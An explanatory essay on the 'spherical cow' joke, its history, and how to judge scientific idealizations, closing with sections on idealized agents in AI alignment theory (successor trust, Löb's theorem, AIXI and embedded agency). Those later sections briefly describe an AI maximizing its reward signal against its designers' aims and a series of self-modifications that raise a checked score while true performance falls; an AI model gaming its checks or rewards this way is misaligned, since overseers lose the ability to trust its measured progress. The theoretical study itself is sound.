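# The spherical cow: when a model's idealizations defeat its purpose

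## What is the joke about the spherical cow, and where does it come from?

A spherical cow is a scientific model simplified so far that it no longer helps with the problem it was made for. The phrase comes from a joke that physicists have told about themselves since at least the 1960s. People in other fields now use it too, usually to criticize a model and occasionally to praise one. The idea is relevant to the theory of AI alignment (the attempt to make artificial intelligence pursue the aims that people intend) because much of that theory is about mathematical agents with unlimited computing power or perfect consistency, which no real machine has.

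In the usual telling, a dairy farmer whose cows give too little milk asks a physicist for help. The physicist looks around the farm and returns a week later with a solution, but it works only for spherical cows in a vacuum.

Students learn to assume both conditions, a spherical body and a vacuum, in their first physics course. A sphere looks the same from every side, so its radius alone describes its shape. A vacuum has no air to slow a moving body. Both assumptions are reasonable for calculating how long a cow takes to fall out of a hayloft. They don't work for studying milk production, because they remove the cow's udder and the air it needs to live.

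### The variants

The animal varies between versions of the joke. *The best physics humour ever* (Crease, 2003) describes about 200 replies to Crease's request for jokes from readers of *Physics World*. A dozen people sent this one. The problem was to make a racehorse run faster, a cow give more milk or a chicken lay more eggs, and the answer always included some form of "Assume a spherical animal in a vacuum". Crease classed it as a joke more about physicists and their supposed unworldliness than about physics.

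Racehorse versions of the joke sometimes add other characters. In one that Boing Boing (2010) reprinted from a newspaper blog's comments, a rich owner offers a million pounds to anyone who can pick winners. A geneticist and a physiologist give up after six months because too many things affect how a horse runs. In such versions, only the physicist has an answer, and it applies to spherical horses in a vacuum. The extra characters make the joke a little less one-sided, because they fail as a result of knowing about horses, while the physicist gets an answer by ignoring everything that defeated them.

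In Koberlein's *Spherical Cow* (2014), the physicist tells the farmer that the first step is to obtain some spherical cows that can breed in a vacuum, so the farmer would have to change the farm to suit the model.

The versions also differ in where the sphere appears. In Redish's *Physicist Joke*, a web page for a physics course at the University of Maryland, the physicist begins his talk to the farmer with "First, let us assume a spherical cow". There is no vacuum, and we never hear the solution, so something useful might still follow. The vacuum version is harsher because the physicist has finished and his result holds only for a spherical cow. It also seems to be newer, since the sphere comes at the beginning in the oldest versions anyone has found.

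### In print, from 1970

The earliest known printing of the joke is in a chapter by A. O. Williams Jr. of Brown University in *Underwater Acoustics*, a collection edited by R. W. B. Stephens. Goranson (2018) transcribed it in *"spherical cow" antedated (?) 1970*, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list. The question mark is Goranson's.

In Williams's story, a big dairy company is losing money and has run out of the usual remedies. In desperation, the directors hire a brilliant, expensive young theorist. Eventually he gathers them at his blackboard and explains that scientists know to pick out the essentials of a problem first, "leaving secondary matters for later corrections". He will therefore begin by "postulating a spherical cow". Williams refers to a figure in that last sentence, so the story was apparently illustrated.

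Williams said that the joke had circulated among scientists "a few years ago", which points to the middle or late 1960s. In December 1973, Steven Stellman called it a "famous story" in a letter to the journal *Science*. In his version, a poultry farm has too few eggs, and a physicist's solution begins "Postulate a spherical chicken".

The best-known telling is by John Harte, an environmental scientist at Berkeley who trained as a theoretical physicist. He named a textbook after the joke in 1985 and told it in the preface. According to *Consider a Spherical Cow* (2018), a blogger's summary of the book, Harte first heard it as a graduate student. In his version, a team of professors led by a theoretical physicist spends two weeks on the farm collecting data. The physicist then disregards the data and writes a report whose first line is "Consider a spherical cow...".

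Harte received his doctorate from the University of Wisconsin in 1965. If he remembered correctly, the joke was circulating by then, which fits what Williams wrote. But he was recalling it twenty years later, so I would not use his account to date the joke exactly. Nobody knows who made it up, or when.

### Before 1970

One would expect the joke to have been told for some time before it was printed. In 1966 four Soviet physicists published an anthology of physicists' humour, *Physicists Joke*, now available in English (Konobeev, Pavlinchuk and colleagues, 2025). In the preface, the physicist Ya. A. Smorodinsky complains that such jokes seldom reach print and "vanish without a trace". The editors had failed to find many of the jokes they had heard.

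The anthology does include a similar joke, a 1938 spoof from the *American Mathematical Monthly* on how to catch a lion. One method is to treat the Sahara as a plane, project the plane onto a line, and project the line onto a point inside the cage. Since the lion is somewhere in the desert, it lands in the cage too. In both jokes, an expert solves a practical problem only on paper. But the lion hunter's mistake is to confuse an operation on a drawing with an operation on a lion, whereas the cow joke is about a bad simplification of the animal.

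A closer forerunner of the joke was serious. Nicolas Rashevsky, a theoretical physicist born in Ukraine, tried in the 1930s to found a mathematical biology at the University of Chicago. Abraham (2004), in *Nicolas Rashevsky's Mathematical Biophysics*, quotes the opening of an argument from Rashevsky's papers on cell division: "Consider a spherical aggregate of tightly packed cells".

His reasons for the sphere were decent ones. Rashevsky compared a growing cell to a round drop of radius *r* that takes in food through its surface and uses it up throughout its volume. The intake per second is 4π*r*²*h*(*n*₀ − *n*), where *n*₀ is the concentration of food outside the drop, *n* is the concentration inside, and *h* is a constant. The drop uses up (4/3)π*r*³*qn* per second, where *q* is another constant. If the two rates balance, then

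*n* = *n*₀ / (1 + *qr*/3*h*),

so food gets scarcer inside the drop as the drop grows. Rashevsky wanted to find the size at which a growing cell must split. That problem turns partly on how surface compares with volume, and for a sphere both follow from the radius.

Many physiologists were unconvinced. When Rashevsky presented a theory of nerve impulses at a Cold Spring Harbor symposium in 1936, Harry Grundfest objected that one of the constants in the formula could vary with the type of stimulus and the experimental set-up. Rashevsky had defended his general method the year before, writing that one should begin with "abstract, over-simplified cases", even if nothing real corresponds to them, and add the complications afterwards as second, third and higher approximations. He argued that anyone who started from real cases in all their complexity would fail.

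Williams's theorist gives the dairy directors almost the same advice. Abraham's account doesn't connect Rashevsky with the joke, and the similarity may only mean that physicists often talked this way. Still, physicists were proposing spherical models to biologists, and annoying them, more than thirty years before the joke appeared in print.

### Mockery and recommendation

In Williams's version, the joke is about a theorist who picks the wrong essentials, not about simplifying itself. His rule is a good one, and most of physics depends on it. But he begins with the shape of the cow when the directors want to know why the company is losing money, and the answer to that might lie in the feed, disease, the breed, the milking or the price of milk.

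The theorist's "later corrections" would not help either. He could add a neck and four legs to the sphere, much as Lehmann did in *Higher multipoles of the cow* (2026), an April Fools' paper with real calculations, but a more accurate outline would not produce more milk. Corrections help when the first approximation is a rough answer to the right question, but his sphere approximates something the directors never asked about.

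Williams himself seems to have been ambivalent about the story. He said it "may guide us" as he began a technical discussion of underwater sound, a subject in which the simplest calculations treat the sea's surface and floor as flat. He may have meant it as a warning or as an excuse for what followed. Either way, in the earliest printed example we can find, the phrase had a respectable use as well as a mocking one.

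Harte clearly means his title as a recommendation. His spherical cow approach is to strip away unnecessary detail until only the essentials are left, and he says the trick is knowing which details can go "without changing the essentials". He also warned that specialists may take offence, since a subject that looks simple to a newcomer may be sacred to someone who has worked on it for years.

The second edition of Harte's textbook *Consider a Spherical Cow* works through 56 environmental problems in this spirit. One of its tools is the steady-state box model, which can treat a lake, for example, as a box with water flowing in and out at the same rate. If the lake holds 100 million cubic metres and 20 million flow through it each year, the water stays for five years on average. This calculation doesn't need the shape of the shoreline, but the shape would matter a good deal in predicting how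 soon a chemical spilled at one end will reach the water intake at the other.

The approving use has reached AI alignment too. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on alignment, defends the sphere in *Perfect rolling sphere*, a 2015 entry that he and others wrote for the AI Alignment Forum's wiki. The entry starts from the racehorse version of the joke, in which the physicist assumes each horse is a perfect rolling sphere. Yudkowsky points out that a perfect sphere is a pretty good approximation to a roughly round wooden ball rolling down an iron trough. He thinks it matters more that you probably can't analyse the realistic case until you understand the perfect one.

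He is right about the ball, but the other point is harder to apply to the horse. A wooden ball rolls, so a theory of perfect rolling is a first step towards a theory of the ball, and friction and dents can be added later. Horses don't roll, so someone could understand the perfect sphere completely and be no nearer to picking a winner. Whether an ideal case is a step towards the real one depends on what the two have in common, and that has to be argued separately for each model.

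### Terms for the argument

A *model* is a simplified stand-in for something, and its *target* is the real thing the modeller wants to learn about. In the joke, the sphere is the model and the farmer's cow is the target.

An *idealization* is an assumption, such as "the cow is a sphere", that the modeller knows is false of the target but makes anyway to keep the model simple or solvable. An *abstraction* leaves out a feature without asserting anything false about the target. For example, a model can omit the colour of the cow's coat without implying that the coat has no colour. The two can be hard to tell apart in practice. A physicist who models the cow as a sphere may think he has only left out the udder, but a perfect sphere has no udder, so his assumption falsely implies that the cow has none.

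A *toy model* is a model made very simple on purpose, to show one mechanism clearly. For example, we could model how milk depends on feed by supposing that all the cows in a herd are identical, and that each needs 8 kilos of feed a day to stay alive and turns every further kilo into a litre of milk. A cow that eats 20 kilos gives 12 litres, and if she eats 22 kilos she gives 14. A tenth more feed yields a sixth more milk, because the first 8 kilos keep her alive in both cases.

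The figures are made up, no herd is like this, and the model may describe cows no more truthfully than the sphere does. But the farmer could use it. He could feed a few cows more and see whether their milk rises faster, in proportion, than their feed. The sphere gives him nothing to try, because it has no part that makes milk. To see this difference between the models, one has to ask whether the assumptions have removed the thing the question is about. Counting the false assumptions, or asking which model looks more like a cow, would not reveal it. People who use the phrase "spherical cow" with care now mean a model whose assumptions have removed that thing.

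## How can you tell whether a simplification removes what matters?

The same spherical cow can be a good model for one question and a useless one for another. Lehmann's cow weighs about 740 kilos and has the density of water, so her volume is 0.74 cubic metres. A sphere of that volume has a radius *r* of about 0.56 metres and a surface area of 4π*r*², or about 4.0 square metres. These numbers are enough to test the sphere on three problems: heat loss, cow tipping, and a cow spinning in space.

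### Heat, tipping and gravitational waves

A cow loses much of her heat through her skin, so her surface area matters. Le Cozler, Dumesny and colleagues (2024), in *One-shot technology for three-dimensional imaging of large animals*, measured 15 adult Holsteins with two 3D scanners. The cows' average volume was about 739 litres, almost exactly that of Lehmann's spherical cow. Their average surface area was 7.5 square metres on one scanner and 6.9 on the other, so the sphere has only a little over half the skin of a real cow.

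That error would matter to someone choosing fans for a barn. The review *Heat tolerance, thermal equilibrium and environmental management strategies for dairy cows* gives the heat production of milking cows in the tropics as 180 to 230 watts per square metre of skin. A cow with 7.2 square metres of skin would therefore produce roughly 1,300 to 1,650 watts. The sphere's 4.0 square metres would give 710 to 910 watts, so fans chosen from that estimate would be too small.

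A sphere has less surface area than any other shape of the same volume. If the air is cooler than the cow's skin, and each square metre of skin loses heat at the same rate on the sphere as on the cow, then the spherical model underestimates the cow's heat loss. So if the sphere can keep cool, the cow can too. But in winter the error is dangerous, because the sphere might stay warm in a wind that would chill a real cow.

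The sphere also explains why calves lose heat faster than grown cattle. As an animal grows, its volume increases faster than its surface, so a smaller animal has more skin for each litre of body. Le Cozler, Brachet and colleagues (2022), in *Three-Dimensional (3D) Imaging Technology to Monitor Growth and Development of Holstein Heifers*, followed five heifers from 2 to 20 months of age. Their volume increased about 5.1-fold and their surface only 2.3-fold. For the same increase in volume, a sphere's surface would increase about 3.0-fold. The sphere therefore correctly predicts that surface grows more slowly than volume, but it understates the difference. The figures for the youngest calves are rough because the scanner had trouble with their thin legs.

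Tipping goes much worse. To tip a cow, someone has to turn her about the feet on her far side, against her weight. If her feet stand a distance *d* to either side of her middle, and the push is horizontal at height *h*, the force needed is

*F* = *Wd*/*h*,

where *W* is her weight, here about 7,260 newtons. The scanned Holsteins averaged 1.50 metres tall at the shoulder and 0.565 metres across the hips. If their feet are as far apart as their hips are wide, *d* is 0.28 metres and *F* is nearly 1,400 newtons. Lehmann takes 500 newtons as the push that a typical person can sustain, and likewise concludes that cow tipping is out of reach "by a factor of a few".

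A sphere touches the ground at a single point, so *d* and *F* are both zero, and the lightest push rolls it over. The spherical model therefore implies that one person could push a cow over, when a real cow would stay up.

The sphere gives the wrong answer because it touches the ground at a single point, not because it looks so little like a cow. A cubical cow of the same weight looks no more like one, and tipping her would take half her weight, about 3,600 newtons. That figure is more than twice too high, but it still leads to the right answer, that one person can't tip a cow. Lehmann's rigid cow can't brace herself or step aside as a live cow can, but adding that would only make her harder to tip.

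The last problem comes from general relativity. A spinning body slowly loses energy by giving off gravitational waves, unless it is symmetrical about the axis it spins on, as a sphere is. Lehmann calculates that a real cow turning about a vertical axis at one radian per second, or between nine and ten turns a minute, loses 5.5 × 10⁻⁴¹ ergs per second. (The paper writes this turning rate as 1 Hz.) At that rate of loss, her rotational energy would last about 6 × 10⁴¹ years.

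Lehmann, with mock seriousness, calls the sphere "wholly inadequate" here. That is true if the question is whether a cow emits gravitational waves at all, because assuming a sphere sets the emission to zero. For almost any other purpose, zero is accurate enough, since a single molecule of air would slow the cow more than the emission would.

Whether the spherical cow is a bad model depends on what the model is for. An *essential assumption* is one whose removal would change the answer to the question asked. The size of the distortion doesn't settle whether an assumption is essential. The sphere gets the skin area wrong by almost half and still gives a usable limit, and it removes gravitational waves completely without doing any harm. The single point of contact is essential to the sphere's answer about tipping, but perfect roundness is not essential to its answer about calves, since real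 calves also have more skin for their volume than grown cows, despite being far from round.

### Ways of defending a false assumption

Philosophers of science have sorted idealizations by the reasons people give for them. In 1985 Ernan McMullin described *Galilean idealization*, in which a scientist simplifies a problem to make it solvable and expects to put the complications back later. *Spacetime Models for Cosmology* (Weatherall 2025) uses the standard school example of a falling weight, in which textbooks ignore air resistance because the effect is small for many bodies and the calculation is easier without it.

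In a *minimalist* idealization, the modeller keeps only the factors that make a difference to the result and doesn't plan to restore the rest, so the modeller has to show that the missing details don't matter. A Galilean idealization is supported instead by a promise to add details later. *Idealization* (Elliott-Graves and Weisberg, 2014) treats these as separate types, along with the practice of using several models side by side, and argues that each type has its own justification.

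In the oldest printed version of the joke, the theorist promises "later corrections". This is a Galilean defence, which justifies a simplification as a temporary step that makes the problem easier to solve. The dairy's directors needed a minimalist defence, which would show that the model already included the factors that mattered most to their problem.

Economists have argued about false assumptions for longer than most, because their models often assume that people calculate perfectly. Friedman (1953), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, held that comparing predictions with experience is "the only relevant test of the validity of a hypothesis". On this view, complaints that an assumption is unrealistic are irrelevant. Friedman wrote that "the more significant the theory, the more unrealistic the assumptions", because a good theory explains a lot with a little and has to leave out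 nearly everything.

Friedman was partly right to judge a theory by its predictions for the things it was meant to explain, because the verdict then depends on the question being asked. The fact that calves have ears is no reason to reject the spherical model's account of them. Successful predictions are also better evidence for a model than the modeller's feeling that its assumptions sound reasonable.

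But the test works only if somebody can check the predictions. Lehmann remarks that experiments on cow tipping face "significant ethical barriers", so anyone judging a model of it has to examine the assumptions instead. A model that has predicted well may also fail on a new question. Friedman himself pointed out that many hypotheses can fit the same facts. If a tax raises the price of a product by exactly the amount of the tax, the market may be competitive, or it may be a monopoly with the right sort of demand. Those two explanations could imply different outcomes when a new firm enters the market, and then it matters which assumptions were false.

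The best-known reply is by the philosopher Alan Musgrave. Musgrave (1981), in *‘Unreal Assumptions’ in Economic Theory*, argued that Friedman had run together three types of assumption. In each case the same words, "the cow is a sphere", can make a different claim:

- A *negligibility assumption* claims that some factor has too little effect to matter. Here the claim would be that the cow's real shape makes no important difference to the result.
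- A *domain assumption* limits where the theory applies. The theory would then hold only for cows that are spherical, or nearly so.
- A *heuristic assumption* simplifies an early stage of the reasoning. The theorist would start with a sphere and replace it before drawing conclusions about cows.

Musgrave argued that Friedman's dictum is false of all three kinds of assumption. If a cow's shape really is negligible, then the negligibility assumption is true of cows, and so it isn't unrealistic. A less realistic domain assumption makes a theory less significant, because the theory applies to fewer things. And a theorist who hasn't yet replaced a heuristic assumption has made no prediction about real cows, so there is no predictive success to excuse the assumption.

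Musgrave also conjectured that an assumption can change from one type to another under criticism. A theorist might first say that the cow's shape doesn't matter. When someone shows that it does, the theorist restricts the theory to spherical cows. When someone points out that there aren't any, the theorist calls the sphere a first step towards a better theory. Each claim is weaker than the one before, but the equations stay the same, so the retreat is easy to miss. The joke's usual punchline, that the solution works only for spherical cows in a vacuum, is a domain assumption left unstated until the end.

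I find Musgrave's distinction more useful than Friedman's rule, because a critic can use it to decide whether to ask for evidence that the effect is small, an example of something in the domain, or the later step. This may be a little unfair to Friedman, though. Mäki argues in *Unrealistic assumptions and unnecessary confusions* that parts of the 1953 essay are ambiguous and inconsistent, so readers can construct several different positions from it.

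### Putting the complications back

The obvious way to find out whether an idealization matters is to relax it and see what happens to the result. This is *de-idealization*, and gases give a clean example. The ideal gas law, *PV* = *nRT*, relates the pressure *P*, volume *V* and temperature *T* of *n* moles of gas, with *R* a constant. It assumes that molecules take up no room and exert no forces on one another. The van der Waals equation corrects both assumptions roughly:

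(*P* + *an*²/*V*²)(*V* − *nb*) = *nRT*.

In the van der Waals equation, the constant *a* stands for the attraction between molecules and *b* for the volume they take up. If both are zero, the equation reduces to the ideal gas law.

For one mole of carbon dioxide at 300 kelvin in a 25-litre container, the ideal gas law gives a pressure only about 0.4 per cent higher than the van der Waals equation does. In a half-litre container, it gives 50 bar rather than 40, which is 25 per cent too high. The ideal law rests on the same false assumptions in both containers, but the comparison justifies using it only in the large one.

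Several philosophers doubt that scientists can, in general, reverse their idealizations, or that they try. Luo and Chua (2026) review the main objections in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*. Tarja Knuuttila and Mary Morgan object that scientists rarely begin with the whole world and subtract from it, so they have no list of subtractions to reverse. Angela Potochnik says that scientists often leave idealizations in place permanently and make little effort to control their influence. Michael Weisberg reads the Galilean programme as aiming at a complete representation of the target, which nobody has for any target.

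Some idealizations are also hard to test for technical reasons. *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* (Rice 2018) discusses models whose distortions are so interdependent that nobody can correct one and leave the others alone. In other cases, the result jumps when an assumption becomes exactly true. A fluid with no viscosity exerts no drag on a ball moving steadily through it. In a real fluid, the drag does not fall to zero as the viscosity does, so the zero-viscosity model is a poor guide to drag even when the viscosity is very low.

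Economics is a harder case than gases because its models have no tidy constants like *a* and *b*. *Defending De-idealization in Economic Modeling* (2022) answers the sceptics with the Bertrand model of competition and two later models that can be read as more realistic versions of it. In Bertrand's model, two firms sell the same product and undercut each other until the price falls to the cost of making it. One assumption is that either firm could supply every customer.

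Bertrand's conclusion that the price settles at cost depends on the assumption that either firm could serve every customer. Say the product costs £1 to make and 100 customers would each pay up to £3. If both firms charge £1, neither makes a profit, but a firm that raised its price would lose every customer to its rival, so both stay at £1. Now suppose that each firm can make only 60 units. If one firm charges £1, it sells out, and the other can charge the remaining 40 customers £3 each and make a profit of £80, so the price no longer settles at cost.

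Luo and Chua agree with critics that nobody can restore every detail, but deny that justifying an idealization requires it. In their account, the modeller has to show that the model is close enough, in the respects that matter, to a more realistic one, which may also be idealized. For example, the van der Waals equation still treats molecules as hard, featureless balls, but it is good enough to show where the ideal gas law fails.

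The more realistic thing doesn't have to be a corrected version of the same model. The first exact models of black holes assumed perfect symmetry, and physicists long suspected that this assumption produced the singularity inside, where the theory breaks down. Roger Penrose and Stephen Hawking later used different mathematics to derive singularities from much more general conditions, without assuming such symmetry. Luo and Chua count this as de-idealization, although nobody relaxed the symmetry gradually. They also count a record of measurements that a model's predictions approach as scientists refine the model.

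*Predictive Models of Dairy Cow Thermal State*, a review, describes a heat model that treats the cow's body as a horizontal cylinder with closed ends. A cylinder 2.5 metres long with the volume of Lehmann's cow has a surface area of about 5.4 square metres, compared with 4.0 for the sphere and about 7.2 for the scanned cows. The cylinder still leaves out the legs, but its closer estimate shows that much of the sphere's error comes from ignoring the cow's length.

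The modeller's purpose decides what counts as close enough, so some readers will think this standard too loose. Luo and Chua reply that the purpose doesn't decide how big the error is. A stick figure may be good enough for studying how people swing their arms when they walk, but it can't show a facial expression, whatever the modeller's purpose. I think that reply works. The account is less helpful when there is no better model or measurement to compare with, because then nobody has shown whether the idealization is harmful or justified.

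### A procedure

These points suggest a routine for checking a model. The toy herd, whose milk depends on feed alone, is simple enough to illustrate it.

1. State the question, and how exact the answer has to be. The farmer's cows eat 20 kilos a day and give 12 litres. He wants to know whether a tenth more feed would bring more than a tenth more milk. A yes or no will do.

2. List the false assumptions, including any that look like mere omissions. The model makes all the cows identical and sets their upkeep at exactly 8 kilos of feed a day. It also has every further kilo yield a full litre of milk, however much a cow has already eaten. Nobody wrote down that a cow has no limit, but the model implies it.

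3. Ask whether any one of these fixes the answer by itself. The figure of 8 kilos doesn't, because the model says yes for any upkeep above zero. The steady litre per kilo is more suspicious. The farmer is asking what the next two kilos will do, and this assumption simply tells him.

4. Relax the suspicious assumption and recompute. Suppose that each kilo beyond 20 yields only half a litre. A cow on 22 kilos then gives 13 litres, a rise of about 8 per cent, and the answer changes to no. The steady litre was an essential assumption. It is worth relaxing assumptions together as well. If half the herd eats 16 kilos and half eats 24, the original model still says yes, so it seems safe to treat the cows as identical. But combine the uneven herd with the half-litre yield, and a tenth more feed for every cow brings nearly 13 per cent more milk. The answer is yes again, because half the cows are still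 on rations where an extra kilo yields a full litre.

5. State what still follows. For a cow that gives 12 litres on 20 kilos, milk rises faster than feed, in proportion, only if the extra kilos yield more than 0.6 litres each on average. That is weaker than the model's original answer, and it no longer depends on the steady litre. It also tells the farmer what to measure, and that he should measure it separately for cows on different rations.

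## Do idealized agents leave out the problem they were meant to study?

Alignment theorists study idealized agents, such as ones with unlimited computing power, because anyone who couldn't solve a problem with an infinitely large computer can't solve it with a real one.

Their favourite example is chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that the Mechanical Turk, a touring chess automaton, must have a person hidden inside. He was right, but part of his argument was that no machine could play chess. He reasoned that gears can do arithmetic because each step follows from the one before, but that a mind has to choose a chess move because the position doesn't determine it.

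In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play chess perfectly. It lists every way the game could continue, marks each final position as a win, a draw or a loss, and works backwards. A position is winning if at least one move from it leaves the opponent in a losing position. The list is finite, because the rules limit the length of a game, but it is far too long for any real computer. Shannon's program is an *unbounded solution*, a fully specified program that would solve a problem if computing power were unlimited.

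Deep Blue didn't beat Garry Kasparov until 47 years later, and programmers needed several new ideas to get there, such as a method for skipping branches that can't affect the choice of move. But Shannon's solution had already shown what Poe missed, that choosing a move is a kind of search. On this view, a theorist who can't write down even an unbounded solution is still in Poe's position.

The argument is sound, but chess is a favorable example because Shannon idealized only the computer and kept the board and rules of real chess. Models in alignment theory often idealize the world as well. Engineers can also build things that they don't understand in this sense. Nobody has written down what makes a photograph a picture of a cow, yet programs trained on examples recognize cows very well. The lack of an unbounded solution therefore doesn't show that a machine can't be built. It is better evidence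 that the builders won't know in advance what the machine will do, which is the larger worry in alignment.

People who defend this method also warn that a theorist may simplify away the very thing that was confusing, or hide it in a term that nobody can calculate. One symptom of either mistake is that the paper was too easy to write. As an example of the second, a theorist might describe a chess program that picks the move with the highest "goodness" without defining goodness. The equations would look complete, but a programmer who tried to write the code would get stuck at once.

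### An agent that builds its successor

An AI system that could design AI systems might build its own replacement, and it would want the replacement to have the same goals. Theorists call this the *tiling* problem, because each agent has to approve another like itself, the way tiles repeat across a floor.

The question was how an agent could trust a successor at least as capable as itself. Even with unlimited computing power, an agent can't do this by simulating the successor exactly and approving it if the results are good, because an agent has to be bigger than anything it simulates exactly. Suppose each agent needs 10 units of memory for its own reasoning. An agent with 100 units can check a successor with at most 90, which can check one with at most 80, and the tenth agent in the line has no room to check anything.

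Theorists responded by requiring that the agent approve its successor on general grounds, without knowing exactly what the successor will do. People do this when they buy a chess program. They can't predict its moves, but they expect it to win.

In the next model, the agents reason by logical proof and have unlimited time to search for proofs. Suppose the successor acts only when it has proved that an action is safe. The first agent could conclude that the successor's actions will be safe if it could establish that whatever the successor proves is true. If both agents use the same axioms, the first agent needs a proof from those axioms that everything provable from them is true.

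Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic from 1955, rules this out. It implies that if a system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can also prove the statement itself. A system that could prove this about every statement could therefore prove every statement, including false ones. An agent of this kind can trust a successor with weaker axioms, but then each generation is weaker than the last, much as with the memory. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of the difficulties that agents face as parts of the world they act on, lists trust in a smarter successor as an open problem.

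This model at least keeps a hard problem. Its defenders compare it to working out how to fire a cannonball around a perfectly spherical Earth with no atmosphere. The cow joke also assumes a sphere and a vacuum, but these assumptions are harmless for the cannonball. To orbit just above the surface, the ball needs a speed of √(*gR*), or about 7.9 kilometres per second, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *R* is the Earth's radius. Real satellites in low orbit travel at about 7.8 kilometres per second. The cannonball model works because it includes gravity and the curve of the Earth, the two things an orbit depends on.

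Newton knew what to keep in his model of an orbit because his law of gravity already fitted falling bodies and the Moon. Nobody has shown that proof is as important to the successor problem as gravity is to an orbit. Engineers mostly judge software by testing it, and the trouble with Löb's theorem might come from insisting on proof.

A newer result suggests that proof isn't the only problem. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) studied automatic checks that accept or reject a proposed change to an AI system. If programs may run forever, no check that always finishes can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. Capping the running time and the number of proposals removes this impossibility, so the result depends on unlimited running time. But the guarantee then covers only a score measured within the cap, and the paper gives a series of changes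 that raises this score at every step while true performance falls.

### AIXI and the anvil

The best-known idealized agent is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. At each step AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. It considers every program that could have produced the observations and rewards so far, and gives each a weight that halves with every extra bit of length. AIXI then takes the action with the highest expected total of immediate and future rewards.

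Suppose only two programs are left, one 10 bits long and the other 12. The shorter has four times the weight, so their probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. One action gives a reward of 1 only if the shorter program is right, so its expected reward is 0.8. Another gives a reward of 5 only if the longer program is right, so its expected reward is 1, and AIXI chooses it. The real list of programs is infinite, and no computer could carry out the calculation.

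AIXI is a good model for some questions. It maximizes its reward signal, whatever its designers meant the signal to measure, so theorists can describe exactly how its aims differ from its designers' aims. *From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), also uses the theory as a fixed reference point for the upper extreme of machine intelligence. The paper calls that end point "theoretically well understood" and uses it to ground a discussion of systems beyond human level.

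AIXI does badly on questions about itself. Demski and Garrabrant compare an agent like AIXI to Alexei, who is playing a video game. Alexei sees the screen and presses the buttons, and nothing in the game can change his brain. Their other character, Emmy, acts in real life. She is an *embedded agent*, part of the world she acts on, so the world can read, change or destroy her. She is also smaller than her world, so she can't hold a complete model of it in her head.

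In the standard illustration, a robot running an approximation of AIXI might drop an anvil on its own computer, because none of the programs it considers as models of its environment allows for an anvil changing how it makes decisions. This exaggerates the problem a little, since some of those programs send a few observations and then nothing more, which is a fair model of death. Damage is harder for AIXI to represent. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) describes a robot cleaning up a nuclear site where radiation in some rooms makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep going back into those rooms, each time planning to behave properly.

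So assuming a boundary between AIXI and its world is harmless when studying how to score well in an unfamiliar game, but the answer to whether an agent will protect itself or change itself safely depends on that assumption.

The idealization is difficult to remove because it was also useful. Demski and Garrabrant show this with an agent that knows its own program and can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. The agent looks for a proof that taking the $5 bill earns $5 and taking the $10 bill earns nothing. If it finds one, it takes the $5 bill. Otherwise, it takes the $10 bill.

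Suppose such a proof exists. Then the agent takes the five, so it never takes the ten. In logic, an "if" statement about something that never happens counts as true, so "if it takes the ten, it earns nothing" is true. The agent can therefore prove that if the statement is provable, it is true, and by Löb's theorem it can prove the statement itself. Given enough time, it takes the five. AIXI avoids this because its actions come from outside the world it is calculating about, so it can work out what each one would earn.

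### Putting the agent inside the world

For years people assumed that AIXI couldn't work as an embedded agent. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) tried to prove this in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They had the agent predict its own actions by the same rules it used to predict its observations, as though the world produced both.

The paper shows that in a very simple world, which repeats the agent's last action back to it, there are sequences of actions for which the agent never learns to predict the world properly. But those sequences are worst cases, and the paper leaves open whether the agent would ever choose one. It also shows that rescaling the agent's probabilities to add up to one lets it learn any world without randomness, whatever actions it takes.

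A more thorough repair gives the agent a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the device. It avoids contradictions by sometimes answering at random. With the oracle, an agent like AIXI can treat other agents of its own kind as part of the world. Wyeth and Hutter think this version resolves the problems in their paper. The agent still has unlimited computing power, though, and they say it isn't clear how it would handle repeated self-improvement.

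Wyeth then combined the two ideas in an agent that uses an oracle and also predicts its own actions. This agent can learn that radiation spoils its decisions, but it may not trust itself. Suppose it is on an island, swims very well, and wants to reach the next island. After jumping in, it could swim or let itself sink. Since it isn't certain which it would do, it may never jump. An agent that planned the whole trip in advance would jump, but it couldn't allow for radiation. Wyeth offered a theorem that an agent with enough trust in itself does nearly as well as possible, but later marked the theorem as broken.

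Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues at Google (2025) go further in the same direction in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. Their agents hold beliefs about whole universes that include the agents themselves, and they use what they know of themselves to learn about other agents. But nobody could run these agents either, and all the agents in a universe have to share the same oracle. Meulemans and colleagues list safe self-modification among the open problems.

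This is real de-idealization, and it shows that theorists can weaken the boundary and keep a workable theory, which wasn't obvious. But the successor problem remains after each repair, perhaps because every repair has kept the assumption of unlimited computing. Wyeth no longer expects the theory of AIXI to explain how agents should use limited computing power, since AIXI would never need a calculator or a notepad. He also concedes that a theory of unlimited embedded agents could turn out to be a "theory of nothing", because every agent inside a limited universe is itself limited.

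The boundary between agent and environment may matter less in practice than in theory. Many people have believed that their minds were separate from their bodies, yet they still learned from pain to avoid injury. A crude fix might teach a machine to do the same, though a signal like pain would be less useful for choosing a successor.

### Agents as maximizers

AIXI is an extreme case of an *expected-utility maximizer*, an agent that gives each outcome a number and picks the action with the highest average. Alignment arguments often assume that a capable AI would behave like one. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah has objected that the description fits any behaviour. If a cow walks in circles all day, we can say that she gives a value of 1 to walking in exactly those circles and 0 to everything else. This makes her a perfect maximizer, but it doesn't help us predict what she will do tomorrow.

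One reply is to limit what utility can depend on. If the cow's utility depends only on how much she has eaten by evening, then walking away from a full trough counts against the model. The model now makes predictions, but someone has to show that the limit suits the animal or machine being modeled, and no theorem about maximizers in general can show that.

### The dispute over experiments

AIXI and the successor problem belong to *agent foundations*, research on mathematical theories of agents in general, meant as a basis for aligning AI. Its critics are more likely to talk about castles in the sky than spherical cows, but their charge is much the same.

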